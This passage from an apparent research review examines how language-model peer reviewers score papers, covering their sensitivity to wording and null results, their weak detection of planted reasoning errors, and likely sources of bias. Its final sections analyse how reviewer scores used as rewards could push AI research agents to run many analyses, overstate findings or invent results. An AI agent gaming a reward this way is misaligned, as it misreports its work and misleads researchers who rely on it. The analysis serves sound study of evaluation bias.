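Al-Amodi also added numbers to 27 abstracts that had none, and their scores rose by 1.64 points. The count of numbers added or removed did not predict the size of the change in either group, so the model may have been responding to whether an abstract contained any numbers. But with so few abstracts, a modest relationship could have gone undetected. The additions are weaker evidence than the removals because another AI system, Perplexity, drafted the added sentences, and they made the abstracts about 40 words longer. Twenty-six of the 27 papers had been rejected, so the result provides little evidence about good papers.

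A reviewer who sees only the abstract learns less from "high accuracy" than from "86.6%", so marking down the vaguer version is partly reasonable. The experiment would better isolate the effect of wording if the model had read the full paper, with the same numbers in the tables of both versions.

### Papers with negative words

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) built an AI system that wrote 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions, and had DeepSeek-R1 review both sets. The system ran no experiments and instead predicted the results. Its papers still averaged 6.21 points, compared with 5.94 for the human-written ones.

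The team then counted negative words in the abstracts, from a list that included "failure", "risk", "bias", "limitation" and "performance drop". Papers with more of these words tended to get lower scores if humans wrote them and higher scores if models did.

These are correlations across different papers, so they can't show that the words caused the scores. Human-written papers with many negative words were often about bias, risk or attacks on AI systems, and DeepSeek-R1 may have scored these papers lower because of their topic, the methods common in that field or something else about them. Many words on the list also describe the problem a paper sets out to solve, as in "existing methods fall short", and the model-written abstracts stayed positive in tone however many negative words they contained. These differences between the papers could explain the opposite patterns even if DeepSeek-R1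 treated the words themselves the same way in both groups.

The list does not identify null results either. A paper that finds a serious security flaw has a positive result in the sense used here, even if its abstract is full of words like "vulnerable" and "harmful".

One test in the same study compared versions of the same papers. A model polished the phrasing of human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while trying to preserve the content, and the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once it had polished 40% of the text. This supports the finding that wording affects scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of negative words.

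*LLM-REVal* tested whether people shared DeepSeek-R1's preferences, using the 15 pairs of papers on matching topics in which the model-written paper had the largest lead over the human-written one. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model-written one in 33.3%.

That is 17 judgements against 10, with three ties, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four. Six of the 13 judges had never reviewed a paper, and three were among the study's authors. But the team had removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that the model-written papers deserved their large lead, but it does not establish that people preferred the human-written ones. It also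 varied who wrote the paper rather than how a result was worded, so it provides no human benchmark for the pattern with negative words.

A few human-written papers still failed after five rounds of revision guided by DeepSeek-R1's reviews. Their ICLR referees had given them middling scores of around 5, and the conference had accepted one. Papers on critical subjects were overrepresented among the low-scoring papers, but there are too few cases to treat this as more than a lead.

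### Caution and null results

Null results are usually worded more cautiously than positive ones, so a penalty for caution looks a lot like a penalty for null results. An author with a large improvement can write that the method "clearly outperforms" its rivals, while a careful author with a null result will write that the study "found no evidence" of an effect. A reviewer who penalises cautious wording will therefore give many null papers lower scores, even if the result itself doesn't affect the score.

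Suppose *w* measures how assertive a paper is, from 0 for the cautious versions to 1 for the assertive ones, and *f* is the number of points that assertiveness adds. For two papers of equal quality, one positive and one null, the expected difference in score is

difference = c + f × (w⁺ − w⁰)

where *c* is the preference for positive results, as before, and w⁺ and w⁰ are the assertiveness of the positive and the null paper. If *f* is 0.54, as it was on average for novelty, and the positive paper is fully assertive while the null one is fully cautious, the difference is 0.54 points even when *c* is zero. The null paper's author would lose those points either way. But in this case rewriting the paper would recover them, whereas no amount of rewriting would help against a real preference for positive results.

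The experiments on wording give evidence about *f* but not about *c*, because the rewriters changed how a paper presented its findings while an improvement remained an improvement in every version. A model that marks down hedged claims of success might still give a high score to a large study that firmly rules out an effect, and a model that ignores hedging might mark down every null result.

To separate the effect of the result from the effect of the wording, an experimenter would need four versions of each paper: a positive and a null result, each in assertive and cautious wording. The average score difference between the positive and null versions, with the wording matched, gives *c*. The average difference between the assertive and cautious versions, with the result matched, gives *f*. The assertive null version could state firmly what the data exclude, for example any improvement of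 more than two percentage points, but it should not claim to prove that there is no effect.

The two penalties may still share a cause. Economists surveyed by Chopra and colleagues wrongly thought null results were less precise than positive ones, and a model may likewise take a hedge as a sign of imprecision. This inference has some basis in ordinary papers, since authors often hedge because they know of a weakness in their work. But in these experiments a rewriting model added the hedges without changing the studies, so the hedges were not evidence of any weakness. Asking model reviewers to estimate each study's precision as well as its quality would show whether they wrongly judge both hedged and null results to be less precise.

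## Do model reviewers notice when a conclusion does not follow from the results?

The best models of mid-2026 find most planted errors when a prompt tells them what to check. Broken reasoning had no detectable effect on reviews by older models, up to GPT-4.1. Even for the newer models, it is unclear how much noticing an error lowers the score.

A preference for positive results does more harm when unsupported claims go unnoticed. Suppose an author turns an honest null result into a positive claim that the data don't support. The claim adds c points, where c is again the preference for positive results. The reviewer notices the problem with probability d and then takes off P points. On average, overclaiming raises the score if

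c > d × P

If P is two points, a reviewer that catches 10% of overclaims takes off 0.2 points on average, while one that catches 80% takes off 1.6. If c is 0.3, overclaiming would raise a paper's average score with the first reviewer and lower it with the second.

### Breaking one link in the reasoning

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych treat a paper as a chain with four parts: the method, the results, the conclusions drawn from the results, and the findings presented as the paper's contribution. A paper is sound only if the method is good and could plausibly produce the results, the results support the conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings. A reviewer can mostly check the steps from results to findings using the paper alone.

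The experiment used 133 papers accepted at large AI and language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini extracted each paper's chain, broke one link, and edited the text to match. It produced up to three damaged versions of each paper.

| Part changed | What the edit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claims more than the conclusions support | A model that beat text-only and earlier speech models now beats "all existing models" |
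| Conclusion | Adds a result that the experiments never produced | A 5% gain in accuracy is joined by an invented gain of 7% |
| Result | Weakens a result but keeps the conclusion based on it | A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

The first example comes from a paper on Spoken-LLM, a model that responds to how people speak as well as what they say. The paper compares it with text-only models and earlier speech models, and the edit changed only the claim about which systems Spoken-LLM outperformed. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to compare that claim with the list of systems tested. Other edits to findings turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped a condition the claim depended on.

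A model's review may change after any edit, so Dycke and Gurevych also made control versions that left the science intact. These switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or changed the layout. There were 391 damaged versions and 540 control versions. The effect of broken reasoning is then

effect = average change after a damaging edit − average change after a control edit

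Three language-processing researchers checked a sample of the damaged versions. They judged that 90.2% of the edits made the paper less sound and that 79.4% changed no more than necessary. But they often disagreed about whether an edit had made the paper less sound, with an agreement score of only 0.20, where 1 is perfect. Some edits, such as inserting the word "significant", were ambiguous.

### No detectable effect on the reviews

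Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve reviewer set-ups. Nine used ordinary prompts with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 or one of two DeepSeek models. The other three were TreeReviewer, which breaks reviewing into a tree of questions, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which their developers had trained on peer-review data. For each set-up, the researchers measured the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score.

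After correction for multiple testing, broken reasoning had no significant effect on any of the three measures for any of the twelve reviewers. Before correction, two of the 36 p-values were below 0.05, close to the 1.8 expected by chance.

To check that the method could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted error and lowered its score. This reviewer showed a clear effect on all three measures. But it caught every error, so the test doesn't show that the method would detect a reviewer that catches only a few.

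The experiment rules out a strong reaction to broken reasoning, but reviewers could still notice it occasionally. With 391 damaged and 540 control versions, the comparison has at best about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. If score changes have a standard deviation of one point, a reviewer that notices one error in ten and takes off a point each time would lower the average by only 0.1 points, which the experiment would probably miss.

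Two opposite effects might also have cancelled out. The edits to findings and conclusions often made a paper sound more successful, while those to results often made it sound less so. A model that prefers positive results might raise its score for an inflated claim it failed to question, offsetting the points it took off when it noticed a problem. The main test pools all three kinds of edit, so it can't detect this. A useful further test would compare the score changes for edits that inflate a claim with those for edits that weaken a result.

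The control edits changed the reviews a lot, which is another reason not to rely on a single pair of reviews. Dycke and Gurevych found that the share of statements appearing in the reviews of both the original and control versions ranged from 27% for DeepReviewer to 57% for GPT-4o-mini with a generic prompt.

### Relying on the authors' own account

This may be because these models judged papers mostly by how the authors introduced them. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave three reviewing systems running on GPT-4o either a whole paper or only part of it. The table shows the average ratings.

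| System | Title only | Title, abstract and introduction | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Review | 4.35 | 5.11 | 5.34 |
| AI Scientist | 2.96 | 3.36 | 3.41 |
| AgentReview | 4.83 | 5.76 | 5.82 |

Adding the methods and results raised the average rating by at most 0.23 points. Three open models also gave the shortened papers at least 95% of the rating they gave the full ones. Similar averages could hide large changes for individual papers, and a reviewer whose scores all fall within a very narrow range would give similar ratings whatever it read. Still, these systems could evidently give an ordinary rating without seeing any evidence for a paper's claims.

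Ye and colleagues also examined 500 papers whose authors had disclosed limitations. The model's reviews overlapped with those limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. Repeating a real limitation isn't a mistake, but a reviewer that depends on authors to point out weaknesses will find few when the authors overclaim and disclose none.

### Newer models and planted errors

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) reused 115 papers from the earlier dataset and counted how often a review listed the planted error among the paper's weaknesses. This is a more direct test than looking for a change in the average review.

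| Reviewer | Underlying model | Findings | Results | Conclusions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

AI-Scientist-v2 and TreeReview caught only about a tenth of the errors in findings, the category that includes inflated headline claims, even with a much larger model. CycleReviewer, the kind of reviewer that supplies the reward in CycleResearcher, caught almost none, but Fang and colleagues had retrained it on a different model and newer reviews. ProReviewer keeps a log of claims to check as it reads. In some of its failures, it recorded the error in the log but left it out of the review.

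The strongest commercial models do much better on other sets of planted errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, November 2025) tested five leading models on 713 errors that undermined a paper's key claims. GPT-5 did best, but identified only 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses per paper.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of planted errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3% when asked to list a paper's problems in one pass. GPT-5.5 found 71.6% when it ran inside OpenAIReview, a system that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. With that system, it found 83.3% of false claims and 85.2% of experimental errors, such as reversed causality and misinterpreted results.

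These figures come from 24 papers in eight fields. The team manually checked 40 planted errors from the wider set and considered 33 clearly valid; the doubtful ones included some of the false claims. The errors also differ from those in *FLAWS*, so the rise from 39.1% to 71.6% doesn't measure how much models improved in seven months.

How many errors a reviewer finds depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some models received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of errors found.

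| Model | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 81% | 61% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 72% | 37% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% | 12% | 37% |

A referee who asks a chatbot to review a paper could therefore get a much less careful reading than the model can give. OpenReviewer, the small model trained on expert reviews, found under 2% of the errors in either field.

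With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 objections to the unedited machine-learning papers. Nine of these objections were judged clearly false when checked, so the model did not get its high score by objecting to everything. But many of the planted errors were in equations, numbers or citations. Many real overclaims are matters of interpretation, such as whether the evidence is strong enough for a claim, and Zubeldia and colleagues left these out because they have no clear right answer.

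Models more easily spot contradictions close to a paper's main claim. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewing systems on 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 conference papers. A model mapped each paper's argument, and the team counted the steps between each contradiction and the nearest main claim. The systems caught fewer contradictions as this distance grew. An overclaim in the headline finding may therefore be easier to catch than a problem in the supporting details. Real errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones, though, because human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions did not fit smoothly with the sentences around them.

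Missing information is even harder for model reviewers to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and all the tested systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration disclosures and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. An author can turn a null result into a positive one this way without leaving any contradiction in the text.

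None of these detection rates shows that models are worse than human referees. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

### From noticing an error to lowering the score

The tests of newer models above count comments, so they help estimate d but not P. A model may mention a serious flaw and still give a high score, as the models in Zahraei and colleagues' study did with some unsupported claims. Model reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers.

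Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested scores directly, though on the work of "deep research" agents, which search for information and write reports with sources but do not run experiments. The team planted one failure in an agent's reasoning, tool use or final report, and two annotators checked every pair of versions. A model judge succeeded if it gave the version without the planted failure a strictly higher score.

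| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |

The highest figure in each column is also the best among all 14 judges. A success rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge usually preferred the flawed version, because ties also counted as unsuccessful. But even in a tie, the judge didn't penalize the agent for the planted failure.

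Scoring individual reasoning steps instead of the whole record raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. A single failure seems to affect the score less when it appears in a long text.

Success rates fell when a judge had to pick the original from a group that included four to seven flawed versions. Some decline is inevitable, because the judge fails if even one flawed version ties with or beats the original. If a judge had an independent 55% chance of scoring the original above each of five flawed versions, it would score the original above all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). The comparisons aren't independent, since they all involve the same original, so the true figure could be considerably higher.

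## Where could these preferences come from?

Nobody has traced a model reviewer's preference for positive results to its source, so the explanations here are conjectures. The preference could come from the published literature that models learn from, where null results are scarce. It could also come from the human scores that developers train some reviewers to match, because a reward for matching those scores would pass on any preference in them. A third possible source is the reviewing instructions, since some of their criteria concern results.

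### Few null results to learn from

*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to extract information from 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010. Among the abstracts of the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference, 94% reported at least one non-null result, 18% reported at least one null result, and 1.7% reported only null results. Just 0.42% claimed to rule out a meaningful effect, which is the most informative kind of null result.

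To work out how many null results there should be, Briggs and colleagues took an estimate from earlier research that the average test in political science has a 25% chance of detecting a real effect. They also assumed, generously, that three-quarters of the hypotheses researchers test are true. With a 5% rate of false alarms, the expected share of null results is

1 − 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.80

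If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, all five will come out null about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). For the model to match the published record, only about 4% of these all-null studies can ever be published with a null result in the abstract. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but selection remained strong under every reasonable combination the team tried.

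The data can't show whether authors or journals do most of the filtering. The problem also occurs outside political science. In psychology, an earlier study found positive results in 96% of standard papers but only 44% of registered reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome. Lee cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

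A model trained on this literature could learn that most experiments produce positive results. It would not necessarily learn that papers with null results are bad, because published papers alone don't show what journals rejected. The few null papers that do get published may even be better than average, so a model could learn to rate them highly. Their rarity would lower their scores only if the model also treated an unusual result as a sign of poor work.

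Some evidence also suggests that models don't simply absorb the literature's optimism. In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol gave probabilities that were too low on average. However, the team had deliberately made half of the hypotheses true, whereas the source datasets were unbalanced. If most drugs don't affect most genes, low probabilities may be reasonable in biology and wrong only for this test. Telling the models to start from 50% only modestly improved the match between their probabilities and the outcomes, so the imbalance probably doesn't fully explain the low probabilities.

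### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures how far a literature overstates its success with a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan estimates the gap at 0.56 (0.92 − 0.36). The 0.36 comes from a 2015 project that replicated about 36% of 100 studies, while the 0.92 is an assumed round figure. Chauhan puts the gap at about 0.60 in drug discovery and 0.35 in cancer biology, and describes all three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

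The gap measures false or fragile successes. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how many null results are missing, which is a related problem. If journals published no null results but every success they published was real, the gap would be zero.

Chauhan then models an AI research system that retrieves papers, writes a synthesis of them and passes it to an automated reviewer. Each stage favours positive evidence by some factor, and the factors multiply:

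1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Chauhan chose these factors based on related research and did not measure them in a working system. A factor of 1.1 at every stage gives a product of 1.33.

The evidence for individual factors is weak. Only the evaluation factor, 1.2, represents a model reviewer's preference, and it is based on findings that model judges favour longer answers and answers in a particular position. Neither is a preference for positive results. The retrieval factor, 1.4, is based partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. That selection has already shaped the literature, so including it in the retrieval factor may count it twice.

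Multiplying the factors also assumes that each stage has the same effect whatever happened before it. Chauhan acknowledges that this is doubtful and argues that the biases probably reinforce each other, which would make the true amplification larger. But it could also be smaller, because if the search returns only positive papers, the writing stage has no null results left to drop.

Chauhan also multiplies the psychology gap by 2.18 to get 1.22 and calls the result an index, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. The paper uses the same symbol for 2.18 and 1.22, which makes it easy to confuse the amplification with the amplified gap.

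It would make more sense to apply the factor to the odds. A literature that is 92% positive has 11.5 positive findings for every null one. Multiplying by 2.18 gives about 25 to one, or 96% positive. The gap grows only from 0.56 to 0.60 because the literature is already so one-sided. But the share of null findings falls by about half, from 8% to 4%, and these are the findings that could correct a mistaken belief.

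A model reviewer that searches for related work would draw on the same record. It might then doubt a sound null result because nearly every paper it found reported an effect. This would be an agreement preference based on beliefs from the search rather than from training. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Training on human scores

Imitation could pass on a preference more directly. In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to review papers. They first trained it on example reviews of ICLR 2024 papers, with reasoning and scores. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out reviews and learns to write the kind that earn more reward. Without the first stage, reinforcement learning was unstable and the model's scores collapsed to around 6. The training set had 17,877 papers, nearly all from ICLR and NeurIPS.

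Part of the reward depends on how close the model's score ŝ is to s, the average human score:

rating reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / (2σ²))

The reward is 1 when the model's score matches the human referees' score and falls towards zero as the two move apart, with σ setting how quickly it falls. Suppose two papers are equally good, but the referees give the one with a positive result 6.4 and the one with a null result 6.0. If σ is set to 1 for illustration, a model that scores both papers 6.2 earns 0.98 on each. A model earns the full reward on both only if it copies the 0.4-point difference, so training pushes it towards the referees' preference.

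Training a model to imitate referees' scores could even create a preference that the referees don't have. Suppose referees score null papers in the training data 0.3 points lower on average, because of flaws that they notice and the model misses. The model can then predict their scores better by taking 0.3 points off every null paper. A careful null study would lose those points too, although referees would not have marked it down. If null papers were stronger than average in ways the model missed, it would learn the opposite preference.

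The rating reward is only one part of ReviewRL's training. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded matching scores alone, the reviews became generic. They therefore added a penalty for missing sections and had a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, compare each review with a reference review, which for many papers was a summary of the human reviews. This comparison could pass on human referees' criticisms of null results as well as their scores, or add the second model's own preferences. They also gave more weight to papers with unusually high or low scores, because so many human scores fell between 5 and 6. That should reduce score compression, but it would not remove any preference already in the human scores.

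Zeng and colleagues did not test whether ReviewRL prefers positive results. The formula shows that it would learn such a preference if the human scores contained one and the model could detect it, but neither condition is certain. The human experiments described earlier involved psychologists, orthopaedic surgeons and economists, not machine-learning referees. If null results are missing mostly because authors never submit them, the scores may contain little preference to copy. The model may also have few examples to learn from. At the rate found in political science abstracts, about 300 of the 17,877 papers would report only null results.

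Imitation is also a less obvious explanation for general-purpose models, which most referees and authors use. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's reviews put more weight on empirical rigour and implementation, while human reviews emphasised novelty and clarity, so the model does not simply reproduce human referees' priorities. The training data for such models may still include public reviews. Preference training widened models' bias towards claims they already accepted, and it might also strengthen a bias towards positive results.

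### Criteria that ask about results

A model with no preference of its own could still mark down null results because of its instructions. CoRL (2026), a robotics conference, evaluates submissions on the "significance and novelty of the results". Referees for AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, are asked on the 2026 review form to explain why a paper's results are highly, somewhat or not significant. "Significant" here means important, but a model could easily take it to mean statistically significant, especially when reviewing a paper full of p-values.

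Another ambiguity is which claim the evidence has to support. Li and colleagues used a rating scale on which a paper with "weak empirical support" or "limited significance" should get 3 out of 10, a rejection. A careful null study gives weak support to the hypothesis it tested but may give strong support to its own conclusion. A reviewer who applies "weak empirical support" to the hypothesis will reject the paper because of its result, while one who applies it to the conclusion may accept the paper.

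Some conferences' criteria explicitly allow for less successful results. ICLR asks its referees whether a paper contributes new knowledge, and adds that this doesn't necessarily require state-of-the-art results. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) list "Negative Results" as a separate type of contribution. If the preference comes mainly from the criteria, the same model should rate null results lower under CoRL's wording than under ICLR's or NeurIPS's.

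*Position* (2024) argues for publishing more negative results in machine learning. It considers existing guidelines reasonable but often abstract, and proposes more concrete criteria, some equally important for positive and negative results and others especially important for negative ones. Vague criteria leave the reviewer to decide what counts as a contribution, and a model may base that decision on what it has learned from the literature or from human reviews.

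Some evidence suggests that the acceptance criteria matter. GPT-4 cited them when it chose the coffee study with the significant result, although its stated reason may not be the real one. Zhu and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini's reviews were highly sensitive to reviewer instructions, but this does not show that the wording of the criteria affects positive and null papers differently.

### How to tell the sources apart

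The clearest tests would change one possible source at a time and measure the preference with matched pairs.

| Possible source | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Published literature | The share of null results in the training text | The preference weakens as null results become more common |
| Human scores | The scores given to null papers in the training data | The preference weakens when those scores are raised |
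| Review criteria | Only the criteria in the prompt | The preference changes without any retraining |

If language-model reviewers prefer positive results because they are asked to rate contribution, the preference should appear mainly in the contribution score. If a null result lowers the soundness score for an identical method, the review criteria are a less convincing explanation.

Retraining a large model on different text is expensive. It is cheaper to compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the chat model made from it. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) did this for eleven pairs of models in *OptimismBench*, though not with research papers. They asked each model for the probability that something would succeed, such as a person passing an exam, and separately for the probability that it would fail. The score was the sum of the two probabilities, in percent, minus 100.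 All five Qwen chat models scored lower than their base versions, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, while all four Llama chat models scored higher, by 15.2 to 40.9 points.

A positive score on Cho and Koshiyama's measure can't establish optimism, though they interpret it that way. A model that gives both success and failure a 60% chance scores +20, even though it treats the two outcomes alike. Their experiment does show that training after the base stage can change probability judgements a great deal, and in opposite directions in different model families. A preference in a finished model therefore need not come from the literature.

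The same comparison with matched papers would be informative, but base models don't reliably answer questions. One in this experiment gave a usable answer only 11% of the time. An experimenter could instead compare how likely the model is to continue a review with "accept" or "reject". A base model may also have been trained on both public reviews and published papers, so a preference found at this stage could have come from either.

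Lee instead proposes giving models records of failed research. In one experiment, models would make the clinical-trial forecasts described earlier under five conditions: with no extra information, with related successful trials, with related failures, with both, and with both plus an analysis of why the failures happened. Lee expects forecasts made with only the successful trials to be worse than those made with no extra information. Another experiment would compare model reviews written with and without failure data in the prompt, to see whether such data help a reviewer find methodological errors. Lee says the hypothesis that they would help is untested.

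Even if adding failure data improved the reviews, this would not show that the lack of it had caused the problem, since extra information can correct a bias whatever its origin. The proposed review experiment also measures error detection, so it would need matched positive and null papers to test for a preference. Lee's other suggestion would address the cause more directly, by comparing medical fields to see whether models make worse forecasts where the published success rate is furthest above the true one. But fields differ in many other ways, so a correlation would be weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the training text.

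The sources may also interact, and changing one at a time could then mislead. Suppose a reviewer trained on human scores and told to reward contribution prefers positive results by 0.5 points, but either influence alone produces a preference of only 0.1. Removing either the training or the instruction would reduce the preference by 0.4 points. Adding the two reductions would give 0.8 points, which is more than the whole preference, so the experiment should also include a reviewer with neither influence.

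## What happens when a model reviewer's score rewards AI research agents?

Research agents are AI systems that plan and run studies and write them up with little human help. Some use a model reviewer's score to decide which papers to keep, or to train the model that writes the papers. If the reviewer prefers positive results, even slightly, both uses could multiply false positives. No study has yet shown this happening. Agents often report effects that don't exist, but they also do so in experiments with no reviewer. In one set of case studies with AI reviewers, the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

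### Filters, feedback and training rewards

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that generates a machine-learning idea, runs the experiments and writes a paper for less than $15. A reviewer built on GPT-4o then scores the paper under the NeurIPS guidelines, with a pass mark of 6. On 500 ICLR 2022 papers, this reviewer passed 31% of those the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human referees in a NeurIPS experiment was 17%.

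The system can use the reviewer's score to select papers for an archive of findings. The model reads this archive, which can include the scores of earlier papers, before proposing its next idea. A preference for positive results could therefore influence both which papers the system keeps and which topics it pursues.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system whose reviewer comments during the research, after the exploratory rounds, once the system is testing specific hypotheses. At the start of each run, a model writes the reviewer's instructions to suit the task, stressing, for example, causal rigour for an epidemiology study or novelty for a search for mechanisms. If a reviewer's preference for positive or belief-confirming results depends on its criteria, that preference could vary from one run to the next.

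*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a model reviewer's scores to train a writing model. The writer produces three drafts from the same list of references, and CycleReviewer scores them. Training then pushes the writer towards the draft with the highest score and away from the one with the lowest. This use of reviews still seems rare. Wu and colleagues list four reinforcement-learning systems in their survey, and CycleResearcher is the only one that trains a writer, while the other three train reviewers.

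To save time, Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results during training. It could therefore report a larger improvement without finding a better method, which an agent running real experiments could not honestly do. If CycleReviewer preferred positive results, inventing better ones would have been the easiest way to earn reward. The main tests in *CycleResearcher* compare review scores and do not measure whether the invented results became more favourable.

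### The best of 20 analyses

Suppose a treatment has no effect and an agent tests it with 20 independent analyses at the 0.05 level. Each analysis has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Now suppose the agent writes up each of its 20 analyses as a separate paper, all equally good, and a reviewer keeps the one it scores highest. If the reviewer ignores the results, the paper it keeps will report a significant result 5% of the time. If it adds even a hundredth of a point for significance, and nothing else affects the scores, that rises to 64%. The paper may describe an ordinary analysis without mentioning the other 19.

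In practice, the figure would usually be lower. Analyses of the same data overlap, so 20 of them offer fewer than 20 independent chances of a false positive. Scores also depend on more than significance. If the scores of equally good papers vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points and significance adds 0.3, the top-scoring paper will report a significant result about 11% of the time, which is still about twice the rate for an unbiased reviewer.

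But an agent can also select results itself, since it has access to the p-values and can write up only the significant analysis. The noise in the reviewer's scores then no longer protects against false positives. The reviewer's preference only has to be strong enough for the agent to learn from it.

### Rewards compared within a group

Some training methods reward an attempt according to how it compares with other attempts at the same task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a training plan for research agents in which the agent investigates each question four times and each attempt earns

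standardised reward = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a group has eight equally good papers, and the two with positive results score 0.3 points higher than the six with null results, the group mean is 0.075 points above the null papers' score and the standard deviation is 0.13. The positive papers therefore get a standardised reward of +1.73 and the null papers get −0.58.

A bonus of 0.03 points would give the same rewards, because the mean and the standard deviation would shrink with it. When the papers are equally good, the rewards depend only on the share of positive papers, p. Each positive paper earns a standardised reward of √((1 − p)/p), so a single positive paper among eight would earn even more, +2.65.

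The size of the bonus matters again when the papers also differ in other ways. The table shows the positive papers' average standardised reward when two of the eight papers are positive and are, on average, as good as the other six.

| Spread of scores from other causes (standard deviation) | Bonus of 0.3 points | Bonus of 0.03 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 0.1 | +1.37 | +0.22 |
| 0.5 | +0.44 | +0.04 |
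| 1.0 | +0.22 | +0.02 |

With a spread of half a point, the effect of the larger bonus falls by three-quarters and the effect of the smaller one almost disappears. A reviewer with compressed scores provides much less of this protection because differences in quality barely change its scores, which is also why its c/b is high.

Random noise in the scores also widens the spread, but it offers less protection over a long training run because its effects on the agent tend to cancel out, while the bonus always pushes the agent in the same direction.

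CycleResearcher's method can also magnify a small bonus, even though it does not standardise rewards, because it uses only the order of the scores. If one of three equally good drafts has a positive result, that draft ranks first however small its bonus. Here too, differences in quality weaken the effect.

An agent that gets a higher reward for positive results might learn to design better methods or choose questions where an effect is likely. It might also learn to try more analyses, overstate a weak finding or invent one. A reviewer that has only the paper and does not detect these problems gives the same reward in every case.

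### Scores that rise faster than quality

Weng and colleagues also used CycleReviewer as a filter after training. When they generated 100 papers instead of one and kept the best, the average score rose from 5.36 to 7.02, well above the 5.69 CycleReviewer gave to papers accepted by real conferences. But three human experts gave ten papers selected this way an average score of only 4.8.

About 0.7 points of this 2.2-point gap probably arise because CycleReviewer generally scores papers higher than experts do. The experts gave papers by The AI Scientist an average of 3.6, and CycleReviewer gave such papers 4.31, though nobody had selected them for their CycleReviewer scores. The other 1.5 points may come largely from selection, since the top scorer among 100 drafts is likely to be one that CycleReviewer overrates. The samples are small, however, and the comparison doesn't show that CycleReviewer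 overrates positive results in particular.

Training had a much smaller effect on the scores than selection did. Without reinforcement learning, CycleResearcher's average score was 5.12, only 0.24 points lower.

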